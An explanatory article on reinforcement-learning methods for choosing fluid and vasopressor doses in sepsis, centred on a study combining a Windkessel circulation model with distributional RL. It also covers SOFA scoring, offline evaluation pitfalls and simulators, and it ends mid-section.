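# Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment: physiological models, learned policies and clinical knowledge

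## How is sepsis treated, and how can a treatment policy be learned from hospital records?

Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for sepsis is a group of computational methods for choosing how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure medication to give a patient with sepsis. A program learns a treatment rule from the records of past intensive-care patients and estimates the uncertainty of each recommendation. This line of work began with *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022), which combined a mathematical model of the heart and blood vessels with a kind of reinforcement learning that predicts the full distribution of a patient's possible outcomes. The paper is called "the Pittsburgh study" below because most of the team worked at the University of Pittsburgh.

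Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. The international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), puts the toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Some patients develop septic shock, in which the circulation also fails. Under the 2016 consensus definition, Sepsis-3, a patient is in septic shock if, despite adequate fluids, they need a drug to hold their mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) at 65 mmHg and their blood lactate is above 2 mmol/L. Lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. Hospital death rates range from 17% to 26% for sepsis and reach about 45% for septic shock, according to the 2026 review *Liberal Versus Restrictive Fluid Therapy in the Early Management of Sepsis*.

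Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and, where they can, by draining or removing its source. While the antibiotics work, doctors also have to support the patient's circulation hour by hour. The research described here is about that support, not treating the infection.

### Fluids and vasopressors

Blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow. Sepsis can lower both. Fluid leaks out of the small vessels into the surrounding tissue, so less blood returns to the heart and each beat pumps less. The vessels also relax and widen, which lowers their resistance. Sepsis can also weaken the heart muscle, which calls for other drugs. Doctors treat low circulating volume with intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution called a crystalloid, and widened vessels with a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that narrows them. Many patients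 have both problems, and a blood pressure reading does not show how much each contributes.

Too little fluid or vasopressor leaves the organs without enough blood, and too much of either causes other harm. Surplus fluid collects in the lungs and dilutes the clotting factors in the blood. *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*, another review from 2026, reports that two-thirds of septic-shock patients treated under a fixed-dose rule end up with fluid overload. A vasopressor can narrow vessels so much that the fingers, skin or gut lose their blood supply. It also makes the heart pump against more resistance, and some vasopressors can trigger abnormal heart rhythms. A vasopressor can also raise blood pressure to its target while the patient's blood volume is still too low.

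How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, remains unsettled. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of crystalloid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram adult), based on low-certainty evidence. They also suggest giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, based on very low-certainty evidence. The evidence for an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg is of moderate certainty. For patients whose organs still get too little blood after the first 30 mL/kg, the guidelines accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and on what the hospital can monitor.

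*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a review from September 2026, covers two large randomised trials of starting vasopressors before patients had received all their fluids. Patients who started early received less fluid and reached their target blood pressure sooner, but they were no more likely to survive. The reviewers think any benefit is probably confined to patients with markedly widened blood vessels. Doctors can recognise these patients by a very low diastolic pressure (the pressure between heartbeats) with a normal or wide gap between systolic and diastolic pressure.

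That last idea attracts machine-learning researchers. If the right dose depends on the patient's current condition, a trial that applies one rule to everybody can show no average effect even though some patients would benefit from a different rule. A program trained on thousands of patients' records might identify those patients. This is still a hope, because neutral trial results would also be expected if timing mattered little for any patient.

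### The SOFA score

Researchers nearly always measure how ill a sepsis patient is with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grew out of a 1994 consensus meeting. *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) explains that its designers wanted to describe organ failure over time, not to predict death, though higher scores are associated with higher mortality. Each of six organ systems gets 0 to 4 points, for a total between 0 and 24. Clinicians normally score the worst value in each 24-hour period. A rise of two points or more in a patient with an infection is the usual working criterion for sepsis.

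| Organ system | Measurement | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in (mmHg) | above 400 | below 100, on breathing support |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, a 15-point scale of consciousness | 15 | below 6 |
| Circulation | MAP, then vasopressor dose | MAP above 70 mmHg, no drug | high-dose vasopressor |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | below 1.2 | above 12 |
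| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | above 150 | below 20 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | below 1.2 | above 5.0, or under 200 mL of urine a day |

The circulation row differs from the rest of the table because its higher scores depend on the drug and dose the doctor chooses. Blood pressure only decides between 0 points and 1. A patient with a MAP of 62 and no vasopressor scores 1. If the doctor starts even a small norepinephrine infusion, the score rises to 3, although the patient may be no sicker than before and may soon be better off. Two doctors who treat the same patient differently will therefore record different degrees of "organ failure".

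In October 2025, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues published a revised score, SOFA-2, in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, using the records of 3.34 million intensive-care patients in nine countries. They changed the dose thresholds and included drugs and devices that the original score had left out, but still based scores of 2, 3 and 4 points on the dose.

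| Circulation points | Original SOFA | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MAP above 70 mmHg | MAP 70 mmHg or more, no drug |
| 1 | MAP below 70 mmHg | MAP below 70 mmHg, no drug |
| 2 | Dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | Norepinephrine plus epinephrine up to 0.2, or any other such drug alone |
| 3 | Dopamine above 5, or norepinephrine or epinephrine up to 0.1 | Norepinephrine plus epinephrine above 0.2 and up to 0.4, or up to 0.2 with another drug |
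| 4 | Dopamine above 15, or norepinephrine or epinephrine above 0.1 | Norepinephrine plus epinephrine above 0.4, or above 0.2 with another drug, or a mechanical pump |

*Doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute. SOFA-2 has separate cut-offs for dopamine given alone.*

A patient on norepinephrine at 0.15 scores 4 under the original SOFA and 2 under SOFA-2. The revision therefore reduces the jump in score when the drug is started, but the score still depends on treatment. SOFA-2 grades circulation on blood pressure alone only when vasopressors are unavailable or ruled out by a decision to limit treatment. It also does not clearly separate survivors from patients who die any better than the original does among patients given vasopressors, the group of interest here. *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring* (Huang, Pan and colleagues,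 2026) compared the two scores in 11,892 sepsis patients who had received vasopressors or similar drugs on their first day in intensive care. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, was 0.731 for SOFA-2 and 0.732 for the original.

Those patients came from MIMIC, the database behind most of this research. It holds de-identified records from the intensive-care units of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2022, and researchers can use it for free after completing a training course and signing a data agreement. The earlier sepsis policies were learned from its predecessor, MIMIC-III, and all use the original SOFA.

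### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the situation the next one faces. For example, a patient with pneumonia and septic shock has already had two litres of fluid. At one o'clock the MAP is 58, and the doctor gives more fluid. At two o'clock it is 57, and the doctor starts norepinephrine. At three o'clock it is 66.

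The *state*, written s, is all the information the program has about the patient at a given hour, such as blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory values, age and past treatment. The *action*, a, is the treatment for the coming hour. Each action is followed by a *reward*, r, a number that the researchers define in advance. In sepsis work, the large reward comes at the end of the stay and is typically +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not. Much smaller rewards during the stay reflect changes in the SOFA score. A *policy* is a rule that maps every state to an action, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step into the future, so later rewards count for a little less.

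To choose between fluid and norepinephrine at two o'clock, the program needs the *action value*, Q(s, a). This is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. If every later decision is the best one available, the value carries a star, and it obeys the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over all actions a′ possible in that state, and E is the average over everything that might happen in between. In words, the value of a treatment now is the reward for this hour plus the discounted value of the best treatment in the next hour.

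Some invented numbers show how the equation works. Suppose that at three o'clock a patient has a value of 12 if their blood pressure has been restored and 6 if it is still low. Leaving the discount aside, these values correspond to survival chances of 90% and 70%, because 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15 = 12 and 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 15 = 6. Suppose also that giving norepinephrine at two o'clock restores the pressure half the time, while giving more fluid restores it a quarter of the time. The average value at three o'clock is then 9 after norepinephrine and 7.5 after fluid. Discounting with γ = 0.9 gives 8.1 and 6.75. Starting norepinephrine also adds two SOFA points, which lowers the reward by 0.25 under a common reward scheme, so its total is 7.85, compared with 6.75 for fluid. Norepinephrine is therefore the better action at two o'clock, and the value of the state is 7.85.

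The same step then gives the value of the one o'clock decision. If more fluid at one o'clock has a 20% chance of restoring the pressure (value 12) and otherwise leaves the patient as they were (value 7.85), its action value is 0.9 × (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 7.85), or about 7.8. This figure assumes the best choice at two o'clock, whatever the doctor in the record did. Because of that assumption, a program can in principle learn a better policy than any of the doctors followed, by combining good treatment in the first hour from one patient's record with good treatment in the second hour from another's.

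### Learning without experiments

Nobody knows the true chances assumed in the example, so the program has to estimate values from data. Each hour in the records supplies one row containing the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A neural network starts with arbitrary values for Q. Training goes through the rows repeatedly, each time moving the network's value for the recorded state and action slightly towards the recorded reward plus γ times the network's best value for the next state. The large rewards at the end of each stay gradually come to affect the values for earlier hours.

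A program that learns a game this way plays millions of rounds. If it overrates a bad move, it tries the move, loses, and lowers the move's value. A sepsis program cannot do this, since trying a doubtful dose would mean giving it to a patient. It has to learn from recorded decisions alone, which researchers call *offline* or *batch* reinforcement learning. The pneumonia patient's record does not show what norepinephrine at one o'clock would have done, so the program can only estimate the effect from other patients who were in a similar state and did receive it.

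The borrowing may work well where there were many such patients, but where there were few or none, the network still produces a number, and no later experience corrects it. The maximum in the Bellman equation makes this worse because it selects the action with the highest estimate, even when that estimate is high by mistake. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite offline learning's known weakness in rare or unseen states as a reason to measure the uncertainty of every recommendation.

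### The first sepsis policies

The usual design goes back to a 2016 workshop paper by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, who grouped patients into a limited number of states and solved for the best policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the groups with a neural network that takes in the patient's measurements directly. The researchers used 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 2,315 (13%) died in hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour windows, from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and described the patient in each window with 48 numbers.

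The team divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each: no dose, and the four quartiles of the doses doctors had given. This made 25 possible actions. The final reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death. Before that, each added SOFA point subtracted 0.125, an unchanged score above zero subtracted 0.025, and a change in lactate added or subtracted up to 2. The team kept these amounts small so that they would not outweigh survival.

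For patients with low and medium SOFA scores, the learned policy resembled the doctors' practice, and both seldom gave vasopressors. Among patients with medium scores, from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest where the doctor's dose matched the policy's and rose as the difference between the doses grew. For patients with scores above 15, the policy no longer resembled the doctors' choices, and agreement with it was no longer associated with the best outcomes. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of such patients in the data and advised against relying on the model for them, although these are the sickest patients, for whom a doctor might most want a second opinion.

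The AI Clinician, published by Komorowski and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, made the approach widely known. It returned to grouped states, which Nanayakkara and colleagues describe as clusters of physiological readings, and kept the 25 dose combinations. Its developers reported that the treatments it selected had, on average, a reliably higher estimated value than those the doctors had given. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. In a second, independent set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. These results all came from existing records, with no patient treated on the program's advice, and other researchers soon disputed how much such estimates can prove.

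The Pittsburgh study kept the ±15 rewards and the small SOFA terms but changed much of the rest. Its program decides every hour, which is closer to how doctors adjust these treatments. It chooses among nine actions instead of the 25 in earlier studies, so that the records contain enough examples of each. The larger change was to the state, which now includes a circulation model's estimates of the quantities that determine blood pressure. Nanayakkara and colleagues added the model because a MAP of 58 can mean either too little fluid in the circulation or widened vessels, and neither a doctor nor a program can tell which from the reading alone.

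## What does a model of the heart and blood vessels add, and what can it not tell apart?

Nanayakkara and colleagues used a formula from physiology to try to separate the two causes of low blood pressure, too little flow from the heart and widened vessels. If a formula predicts blood pressure from the heart's pumping and the vessels' resistance, a program can search for the values that would produce the pressures in a patient's record and choose a treatment accordingly. This works only if a single set of values fits the record, but many sets fit ordinary blood pressure readings.

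### From hospital record to recommendation

Nanayakkara and colleagues used the records of 18,472 adults from MIMIC-III who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, of whom 1,828 (10%) died, according to the appendix to their preprint. They excluded patients with no recorded weight and patients with more than a quarter of their values missing. They also excluded those who left intensive care alive but died later in the hospital, because such a patient's last intensive-care reading marks neither a death nor a recovery. Each record starts at admission to intensive care and has one row per hour, for about 2.6 million rows across all patients. When an hour has no new measurement, the previous value carries over.

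The nine hourly actions combine three levels of fluid with three of vasopressor. The fluid levels are none, up to 500 mL and more than 500 mL. The vasopressor levels are none, up to 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute and above that, with other drugs converted to the equivalent dose of norepinephrine. These bands are wide, and the middle fluid band groups a 50 mL drip with a 450 mL bolus. The researchers argue, fairly, that few physicians would see much difference between 100 and 200 mL over one hour, but that is a much smaller gap.

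The state consists of 41 numbers:

| Group | How many | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 3 | Age, sex, weight |
| Vital signs | 7 | Heart rate, three blood pressures, temperature, oxygen saturation, breathing rate |
| Organ-failure scores | 5 | Total SOFA and its liver, kidney, brain and circulation parts |
| Laboratory values | 12 | Among them creatinine, urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, platelets, sodium |
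| Laboratory history | 10 | A summary of past results |
| Circulation | 4 | Inferred from the circulation model |

A separate neural network produces the laboratory history, because blood tests come only about every 12 hours and how the values change may be informative. Another network uses the 41 numbers to estimate the range of outcomes to expect after each of the nine actions. The final recommendation also accounts for the program's uncertainty and what clinicians usually did in similar states.

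### The arteries as an elastic reservoir

The circulation numbers come from a two-element Windkessel model. (The German word means an air chamber, like the ones that smoothed the jet of old hand-pumped fire engines.) The heart pumps in bursts, the large arteries stretch to hold each burst, and the blood then drains out through the small vessels until the next beat. The model describes the vessels with two numbers. Compliance, C, is how many millilitres the arteries take up for each extra mmHg of pressure, so stiff arteries have a low compliance. Resistance, R, is how strongly the small vessels oppose the outflow. The pressure P then obeys

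dP/dt = −P/(RC) + Q/C

where Q is the flow of blood from the heart into the arteries. (The paper describes Q as a volume, but the units only work for a flow.) Blood drains out at a rate of P/R, and each millilitre that leaves lowers the pressure by 1/C, which gives the first term. The second term is the same effect in reverse, for blood coming in.

Nanayakkara and colleagues give the solution without the steps in between, which are short. They treat each heartbeat as an instant injection of one stroke volume, SV. The pressure therefore jumps by SV/C at each beat, from its lowest (diastolic) value to its highest (systolic) value. Nothing flows in until the next beat, so the pressure decays exponentially, and over the time T between beats it falls by a factor of e^(−T/RC). If the heartbeat is regular, the pressure ends up back at the diastolic value. This gives two conditions:

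P_sys − P_dias = SV/C

P_dias = P_sys · e^(−T/RC)

Solving them gives the two pressures that a monitor displays:

P_sys = (SV/C) / (1 − e^(−T/RC))

P_dias = (SV/C) · e^(−T/RC) / (1 − e^(−T/RC))

The mean pressure is the area under the decay curve divided by T:

MAP = SV · R / T = SV · F · R / 60

Here F is the heart rate in beats per minute and T is in seconds. Cardiac output (CO) is SV × F, so the last formula is the familiar rule that mean pressure equals output times resistance, with a factor of 60 to convert minutes to seconds.

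This is about the simplest model of the arteries that still produces a pulse. It leaves out the veins, the total blood volume and the heart muscle. Nanayakkara and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that earlier researchers had used the model to predict responses to vasopressors and to estimate cardiac output.

### Running the equations backwards

To get from pressures back to R, C and SV, the researchers built an autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Normally the network learns both halves. Here the Windkessel equations take the place of the second half and stay fixed, so the few numbers in the middle have to play the part of resistance, compliance, stroke volume and the time between beats. The researchers added heart rate as a fifth quantity, although monitors measure it directly, because fluids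 and vasopressors can change it. (The other groups in the table account for 37 of the 41 numbers, so only four of the five can be in the state.)

The learned half has three networks. The first estimates the initial state of the circulation from the patient's characteristics. The second, a recurrent network that carries a memory from hour to hour, summarises the vital signs and organ-failure scores up to the present. The third, a transition network, updates the circulation estimate using the previous estimate, the treatment and this summary. Because the treatment is an input, information about the current decision could leak into the state. The equations then turn the updated estimate into systolic, diastolic and mean pressure, and training adjusts all three networks together until these pressures and the heart rate are close to the recorded values.

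The current pressures are themselves among the inputs, so the network could simply work from them and ignore the patient's history. To discourage this, the researchers set inputs to zero at random during training, each with a probability of 10 to 25%. When the systolic pressure is missing, the network has to estimate it from earlier hours and from the treatment. Nanayakkara and colleagues report how the reconstruction holds up as more of the input disappears:

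| Inputs deleted | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 45 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 59 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 258 | 16.1 |

The paper does not report the square roots, which give a rough idea of the typical error in mmHg or beats per minute, assuming the researchers averaged over the four outputs rather than summing them. An error of 7 or 8 mmHg with a quarter of the inputs missing is respectable, but 16 mmHg would be too large to be useful at the bedside.

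The treatment program uses the network trained with 10% deletion, according to the appendix by Nanayakkara and colleagues. At that rate, all four current readings remain in about two-thirds of the hours (0.9 to the fourth power is 0.66), so the network usually still has the values it has to reproduce and has only a modest incentive to use history.

Nanayakkara and colleagues conclude from the reconstructions that the autoencoder has learned an effective representation of the patient's cardiovascular state. But the table reports errors only for pressures and heart rates. They did not compare inferred stroke volume or resistance with measured values, and a network can reproduce the pressures correctly while getting both stroke volume and resistance wrong.

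### Two patients with the same blood pressure

The following calculations use the paper's equations but do not appear in it. A patient with a blood pressure of 90/50 mmHg has a pulse pressure, the gap between systolic and diastolic, of 40 mmHg. Pulse pressure equals stroke volume divided by compliance (SV/C), so the reading determines only their ratio. The ratio of diastolic to systolic pressure equals e^(−T/RC), where T is the time between beats. At a heart rate of 100 beats per minute, T is 0.6 seconds, and a ratio of 50/90 makes RC equal to 1.02 seconds. This determines the product of R and C, but not either value separately.

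The mean pressure does not help, because in this model it follows from the other two. It equals the pulse pressure divided by the natural logarithm of systolic over diastolic, which comes to 68 mmHg. That leaves three unknowns (R, C and SV) with two independent equations. Any value of C will do, and once someone has chosen it, the rest follows:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure (mmHg) | 90/50 | 90/50 |
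| Mean pressure (mmHg) | 68 | 68 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 100 | 100 |
| Compliance (mL/mmHg) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Stroke volume (mL) | 60 | 30 |
| Cardiac output (L/min) | 6 | 3 |
| Resistance (mmHg·s/mL) | 0.68 | 1.36 |

Patient A has a healthy cardiac output and relaxed blood vessels, so a vasopressor would make sense. Patient B's heart pumps half as much blood against twice the resistance. Narrowing B's vessels further could raise the pressure without getting more blood to the organs, so a doctor would first want to know whether B lacks fluid or has a weak heart. The researchers added a circulation model to tell such patients apart, but it gives both the same pressures. Multiplying stroke volume (SV) and compliance (C) by any number and dividing resistance (R) by the same number changes none of the model's outputs.

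A very low diastolic pressure with a normal or wide pulse pressure is the bedside sign of markedly widened vessels, but it has the same problem. A wide pulse pressure indicates a large stroke volume only if the arteries are about as elastic as usual. Arteries stiffen with age, so an elderly patient can have a wide pulse pressure despite a small stroke volume.

Knowing Patient B's stroke volume would still not be enough to choose a treatment. Stroke volume may be low because too little blood returns to the heart or because the heart muscle is weak. Fluid helps if the heart is underfilled but can do harm if the muscle is weak. Nanayakkara and colleagues write that a mechanistic model offers an indirect way to estimate heart function, but this model contains nothing that would distinguish the two causes.

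Some combinations of the hidden quantities can be recovered, but they reduce to familiar measurements. One figure by Nanayakkara and colleagues plots CO × R for two patients over their stay, labelled in the caption as an unidentifiable cardiovascular state. By the model's own formula, CO × R is 60 times the mean arterial pressure. The product can therefore be calculated even though CO and R can't be identified separately, and the curve adds nothing to the blood pressure chart. Similarly, SV × R equals 60 times the mean pressure divided by the heart rate. The program recommends vasopressors more often as SV × R falls, which happens when mean pressure falls relative to heart rate. Doctors already use a similar ratio, the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure.

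### Do baselines and history solve the problem?

Nanayakkara and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden quantities are typically not all identifiable. To get a better approximation, they had the network estimate only deviations from fixed baselines. This should keep the estimates in a plausible range, but it fills in the missing number by assumption. If the baseline compliance is 1.5, the network can assign Patient A's circulation to Patient B and still reproduce every pressure perfectly, so training never corrects the error.

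The patient's history helps more with estimating changes than absolute levels. If compliance stays constant for a few hours and the pulse pressure rises from 40 to 50 mmHg after a litre of fluid, the stroke volume has risen by a quarter, whatever the compliance is. This would be useful to know, since doctors give fluid to try to raise the stroke volume. But nothing in the published design holds compliance constant, so the network could fit the rise equally well with stiffer arteries. Even with constant compliance, doubling the stroke volume and compliance and halving the resistance for every hour of the stay would reproduce the same record.

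Treatments could determine the scale if the model contained a known effect in absolute units, such as how many millilitres of stroke volume a litre of fluid adds in a given patient. But the transition network starts without this information and learns the effects of treatment from the same pressures.

The researchers also suggest that the combinations that can be identified should still give the program useful information. This seems partly right. An estimate based on several hours of data could be a better guide than one noisy reading, and the program does use the inferred values. When Nanayakkara and colleagues shuffled each input in turn to see how much the program's estimates changed, resistance and stroke volume (importance scores of 0.227 and 0.225) mattered about as much as mean pressure (0.225). Other parts of the state may also help tell Patient A from Patient B. Age is a clue to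 arterial stiffness, and low cardiac output can affect the kidneys and the patient's consciousness. The network that values the treatments receives all of this information, so it might learn to treat the two patients differently even though the circulation model cannot separate them.

So the inferred values could improve the recommendations even if their labels are wrong. Wrong labels matter more when the values are used to explain a recommendation. If a doctor is told that the program recommends a vasopressor because resistance is low, the doctor would reasonably take the low resistance as a fact about the patient, when it may only reflect the baseline. Nanayakkara and colleagues say they have not fully examined how the inferred physiological state relates to the recommendations, or whether the recommendations make clinical sense given that state.

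### What a measurement of flow would change

A single measurement of stroke volume, for example by ultrasound, would tell the two patients apart. If it were 60 mL, the compliance would be 60/40, or 1.5, and the resistance could then be calculated. The 41 numbers in the state include no measurement of flow or of pressure in the veins.

Sasaki, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy*, describe a system that uses both. It is a conventional feedback controller without reinforcement learning, and the team tested it for an hour in eight anaesthetised dogs after inducing shock with a bacterial toxin. The system uses arterial pressure, cardiac output and the pressure in the large veins near the heart to calculate the resistance and the volume of blood stretching the vessels. It then adjusts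 norepinephrine to correct the resistance and fluid to correct the volume.

The toxin lowered the dogs' median arterial pressure from 82 to 52 mmHg. Arterial resistance did not change significantly, although researchers use this toxin to imitate shock from widened vessels. Cardiac output fell from 132 to 90 mL per minute per kilogram, and the volume of blood stretching the vessels also fell. A study of eight animals could miss a moderate drop in resistance, but a program that attributed every low pressure to low resistance would still have missed most of what was wrong with these dogs. The controller brought pressure and output back to their target ranges within about four minutes.

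The experiment also indicates how hard it is to estimate flow from pressure. The system estimates cardiac output from the shape of the arterial pressure wave, which contains far more detail than hourly readings. Sasaki and colleagues also calibrated the estimate once in each dog against a flow probe around the aorta. Even so, about 95% of the estimates fell between 14% of mean output below the probe's value and 33% above it. If the estimate is too low, the calculated volume is too low and the resistance too high, so the controller gives too much fluid and too little norepinephrine. An estimate that is too high causes the opposite error. The Pittsburgh program does not calculate doses directly from resistance, so its errors would have less predictable effects. But it has no calibration, and Patient A's output is double Patient B's, a much larger gap than the monitor's usual error.

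### Leaving the circulation model out

If the combinations that can be identified are all functions of blood pressure and heart rate, the program could use those readings directly, without the model. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024) took this purely data-driven approach in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on 20,496 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, once with its 48 variables and once with only six: heart rate, systolic pressure, diastolic pressure, shock index, oxygen saturation and ventilator use. They estimated the value of each policy from the records, with a reward of +100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died.

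| Policy | Best average value in 250 runs |
|---|---|
| Six cardiorespiratory variables | 97.3 |
| No fluid or vasopressor, ever | 92.9 |
| Six least informative variables | 91.0 |
| All 48 variables | 90.4 |
| Random treatment | 82.6 |
| Clinicians | 53.3 |

At face value, six bedside readings beat everything else, and nobody needs a circulation model. Drudi and colleagues do conclude that cardiorespiratory variables alone would be enough for a reliable program. But the method also puts a policy of never treating anyone above the full 48-variable policy, and puts random treatment far above the clinicians. A yardstick that ranks untreated shock ahead of ordinary intensive care cannot establish which description of the patient is best. (The researchers themselves caution that such estimates do not guarantee an advantage over standard care.)

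Blood pressure readings do carry a lot of information for prediction. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* (September 2026) used hospital records to predict which patients with septic shock would stabilise soon after starting a vasopressor, and early blood pressure readings accounted for a substantial part of the accuracy. The paper warns against treating this prediction as a measure of how well a patient responds to the drug. A patient may stabilise for other reasons, and choosing a treatment requires knowing the drug's own effect.

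The missing experiment is a direct comparison between a program that has the inferred circulation values and one that does not, using the same patients and algorithm. Nanayakkara and colleagues checked their vasopressor findings by varying the sampling of the training data, the learning algorithm and the way they combined several networks, but every variant kept the circulation values.

### Later simulators and digital twins

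Little later work combines a circulation model with reinforcement learning for septic shock. Researchers have instead mostly used patient models as simulators, to train policies or test finished ones. Nanayakkara and colleagues had suggested simulated trials with more detailed physiology as a first step towards showing that a policy is safe.

Many such simulators are called "digital twins". *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (2026) reserves that term for a model that receives a patient's data and also feeds back into the patient's treatment. It calls a model a "digital shadow" if data flows only one way. By that definition, the dog controller is a twin, but the Pittsburgh model is at most a shadow because no patient has received treatment based on its advice.

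Sepsis simulators have usually not used physiological equations. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a neural network to predict how a patient's measurements would change over the next four hours, and used it to improve a policy that initially copied clinicians. The predictions sometimes followed the trend in a patient's SOFA score, but they got worse the further ahead the simulation ran. Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-MPC*, trained the kind of network that underlies language models on intensive-care records from eight hospitals. Their system simulates several possible treatments, picks the one with the best predicted result for the clinician's chosen goal, applies the first step and then repeats the process with new data, rather than following a fixed policy. The study focuses on corticosteroids rather than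 fluids and vasopressors. The system did about as well as reinforcement learning in estimates from past records, and better in simulation.

Outside sepsis, researchers have combined reinforcement learning with far more detailed physiology. *A reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize resource utilization in combat casualty care* (December 2025) uses a 74-equation model of the heart and lungs to generate synthetic casualties, and trains a program to divide a limited supply of fluid among them. These casualties are bleeding, so the cause of their low blood pressure is known from the start. This makes the problem easier than sepsis, where the cause is uncertain. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 98 simulated patients with respiratory failure to test a ventilation policy learned from records.

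*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark most similar to the Pittsburgh approach. It combines simplified physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them, fitted separately to each patient's record. The sepsis version has equations for oxygen, lactate, urine output, bilirubin and consciousness, but none for blood pressure. A second version, for acute low blood pressure, includes the circulation. It tracks the circulating volume by adding the fluid a patient receives and subtracting urine and leakage, then converts this volume into a stroke volume with the Frank–Starling relation, the rule that a fuller heart pumps more with each beat. Because fluid and urine are measured in millilitres, this model is tied to real volumes in a way the Windkessel model is not, although it still needs an assumed starting volume.

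In ten simulated test patients, policies trained on each patient's own simulator kept the mean pressure at 65 mmHg or above 96% of the time, compared with 54% for a policy trained on a model of the whole population. Differences between patients therefore matter in this simulator. But Wang and colleagues built each individual simulator from the patient's complete record, which no doctor has when treatment begins, and the records for this version were synthetic. They describe the result as a benchmark for comparing algorithms, not as a validated digital twin, because a record contains a patient's response only to the treatment they received.

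## How does distributional reinforcement learning represent a patient's possible outcomes?

Suppose a doctor scores outcomes from −15 for death to +15 for full recovery, with 5 for survival with lasting kidney damage. Patient C is certain to survive with kidney damage. Patient D has a two-thirds chance of full recovery and a one-third chance of dying. Both have an expected score of 5 (for D, 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 15 = 5). A program that learns only action values, as the first sepsis programs did, would give C and D the same number, although only D is at risk of dying.

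Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible total reward is, not just the average. The result is the *return distribution*, and its mean is the ordinary action value Q. Nanayakkara and colleagues adopted the method partly so that a clinician could see the range of outcomes to expect after each treatment.

### The reward

The shape of the distribution depends on what the researchers reward. Nanayakkara and colleagues kept the 15 for survival and −15 for death from earlier work but dropped the lactate term, because their records contained few lactate measurements. Every hour before the last therefore earns a small amount that depends only on the SOFA score:

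r = −0.125 × (change in SOFA), or −0.025 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero

(The published formula puts the change inside an indicator function, which would penalise improvement as much as deterioration. This is probably a misprint, since Raghu and colleagues, who designed the reward, multiply by the change itself.)

When norepinephrine adds two SOFA points, the patient loses 0.25 in reward, which is small compared with the 30-point difference between survival and death. Lowering the risk of death by one percentage point adds 0.3, which outweighs the penalty. The patient also regains the 0.25 when the SOFA score falls after the drug stops, so the penalty is permanent only for patients who die while still on it.

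The 0.025 penalty for an unchanged score is even smaller, but it accumulates. Raghu and colleagues applied it once per four-hour window for at most 72 hours, so a patient's total could not exceed 0.45. The Pittsburgh program applies it every hour for the whole stay. Survivors spent an average of 5 days and 13 hours in intensive care, according to the appendix by Nanayakkara and colleagues. If a score stayed constant above zero for that long, the penalties would total 3.3 points, as much as the penalty for a rise of 11 percentage points in the risk of death.

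### How C51 learns a distribution

The program uses C51, an algorithm that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017. C51 places probability on 51 fixed points. Nanayakkara and colleagues space these points 0.72 apart, from −18 to 18. The upper limit is the reward of 15 for survival plus 3, the most a patient could gain by going from a SOFA score of 24 to 0. For each of the nine treatments, the network outputs 51 probabilities that add up to 1.

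These distributions obey their own version of the Bellman equation:

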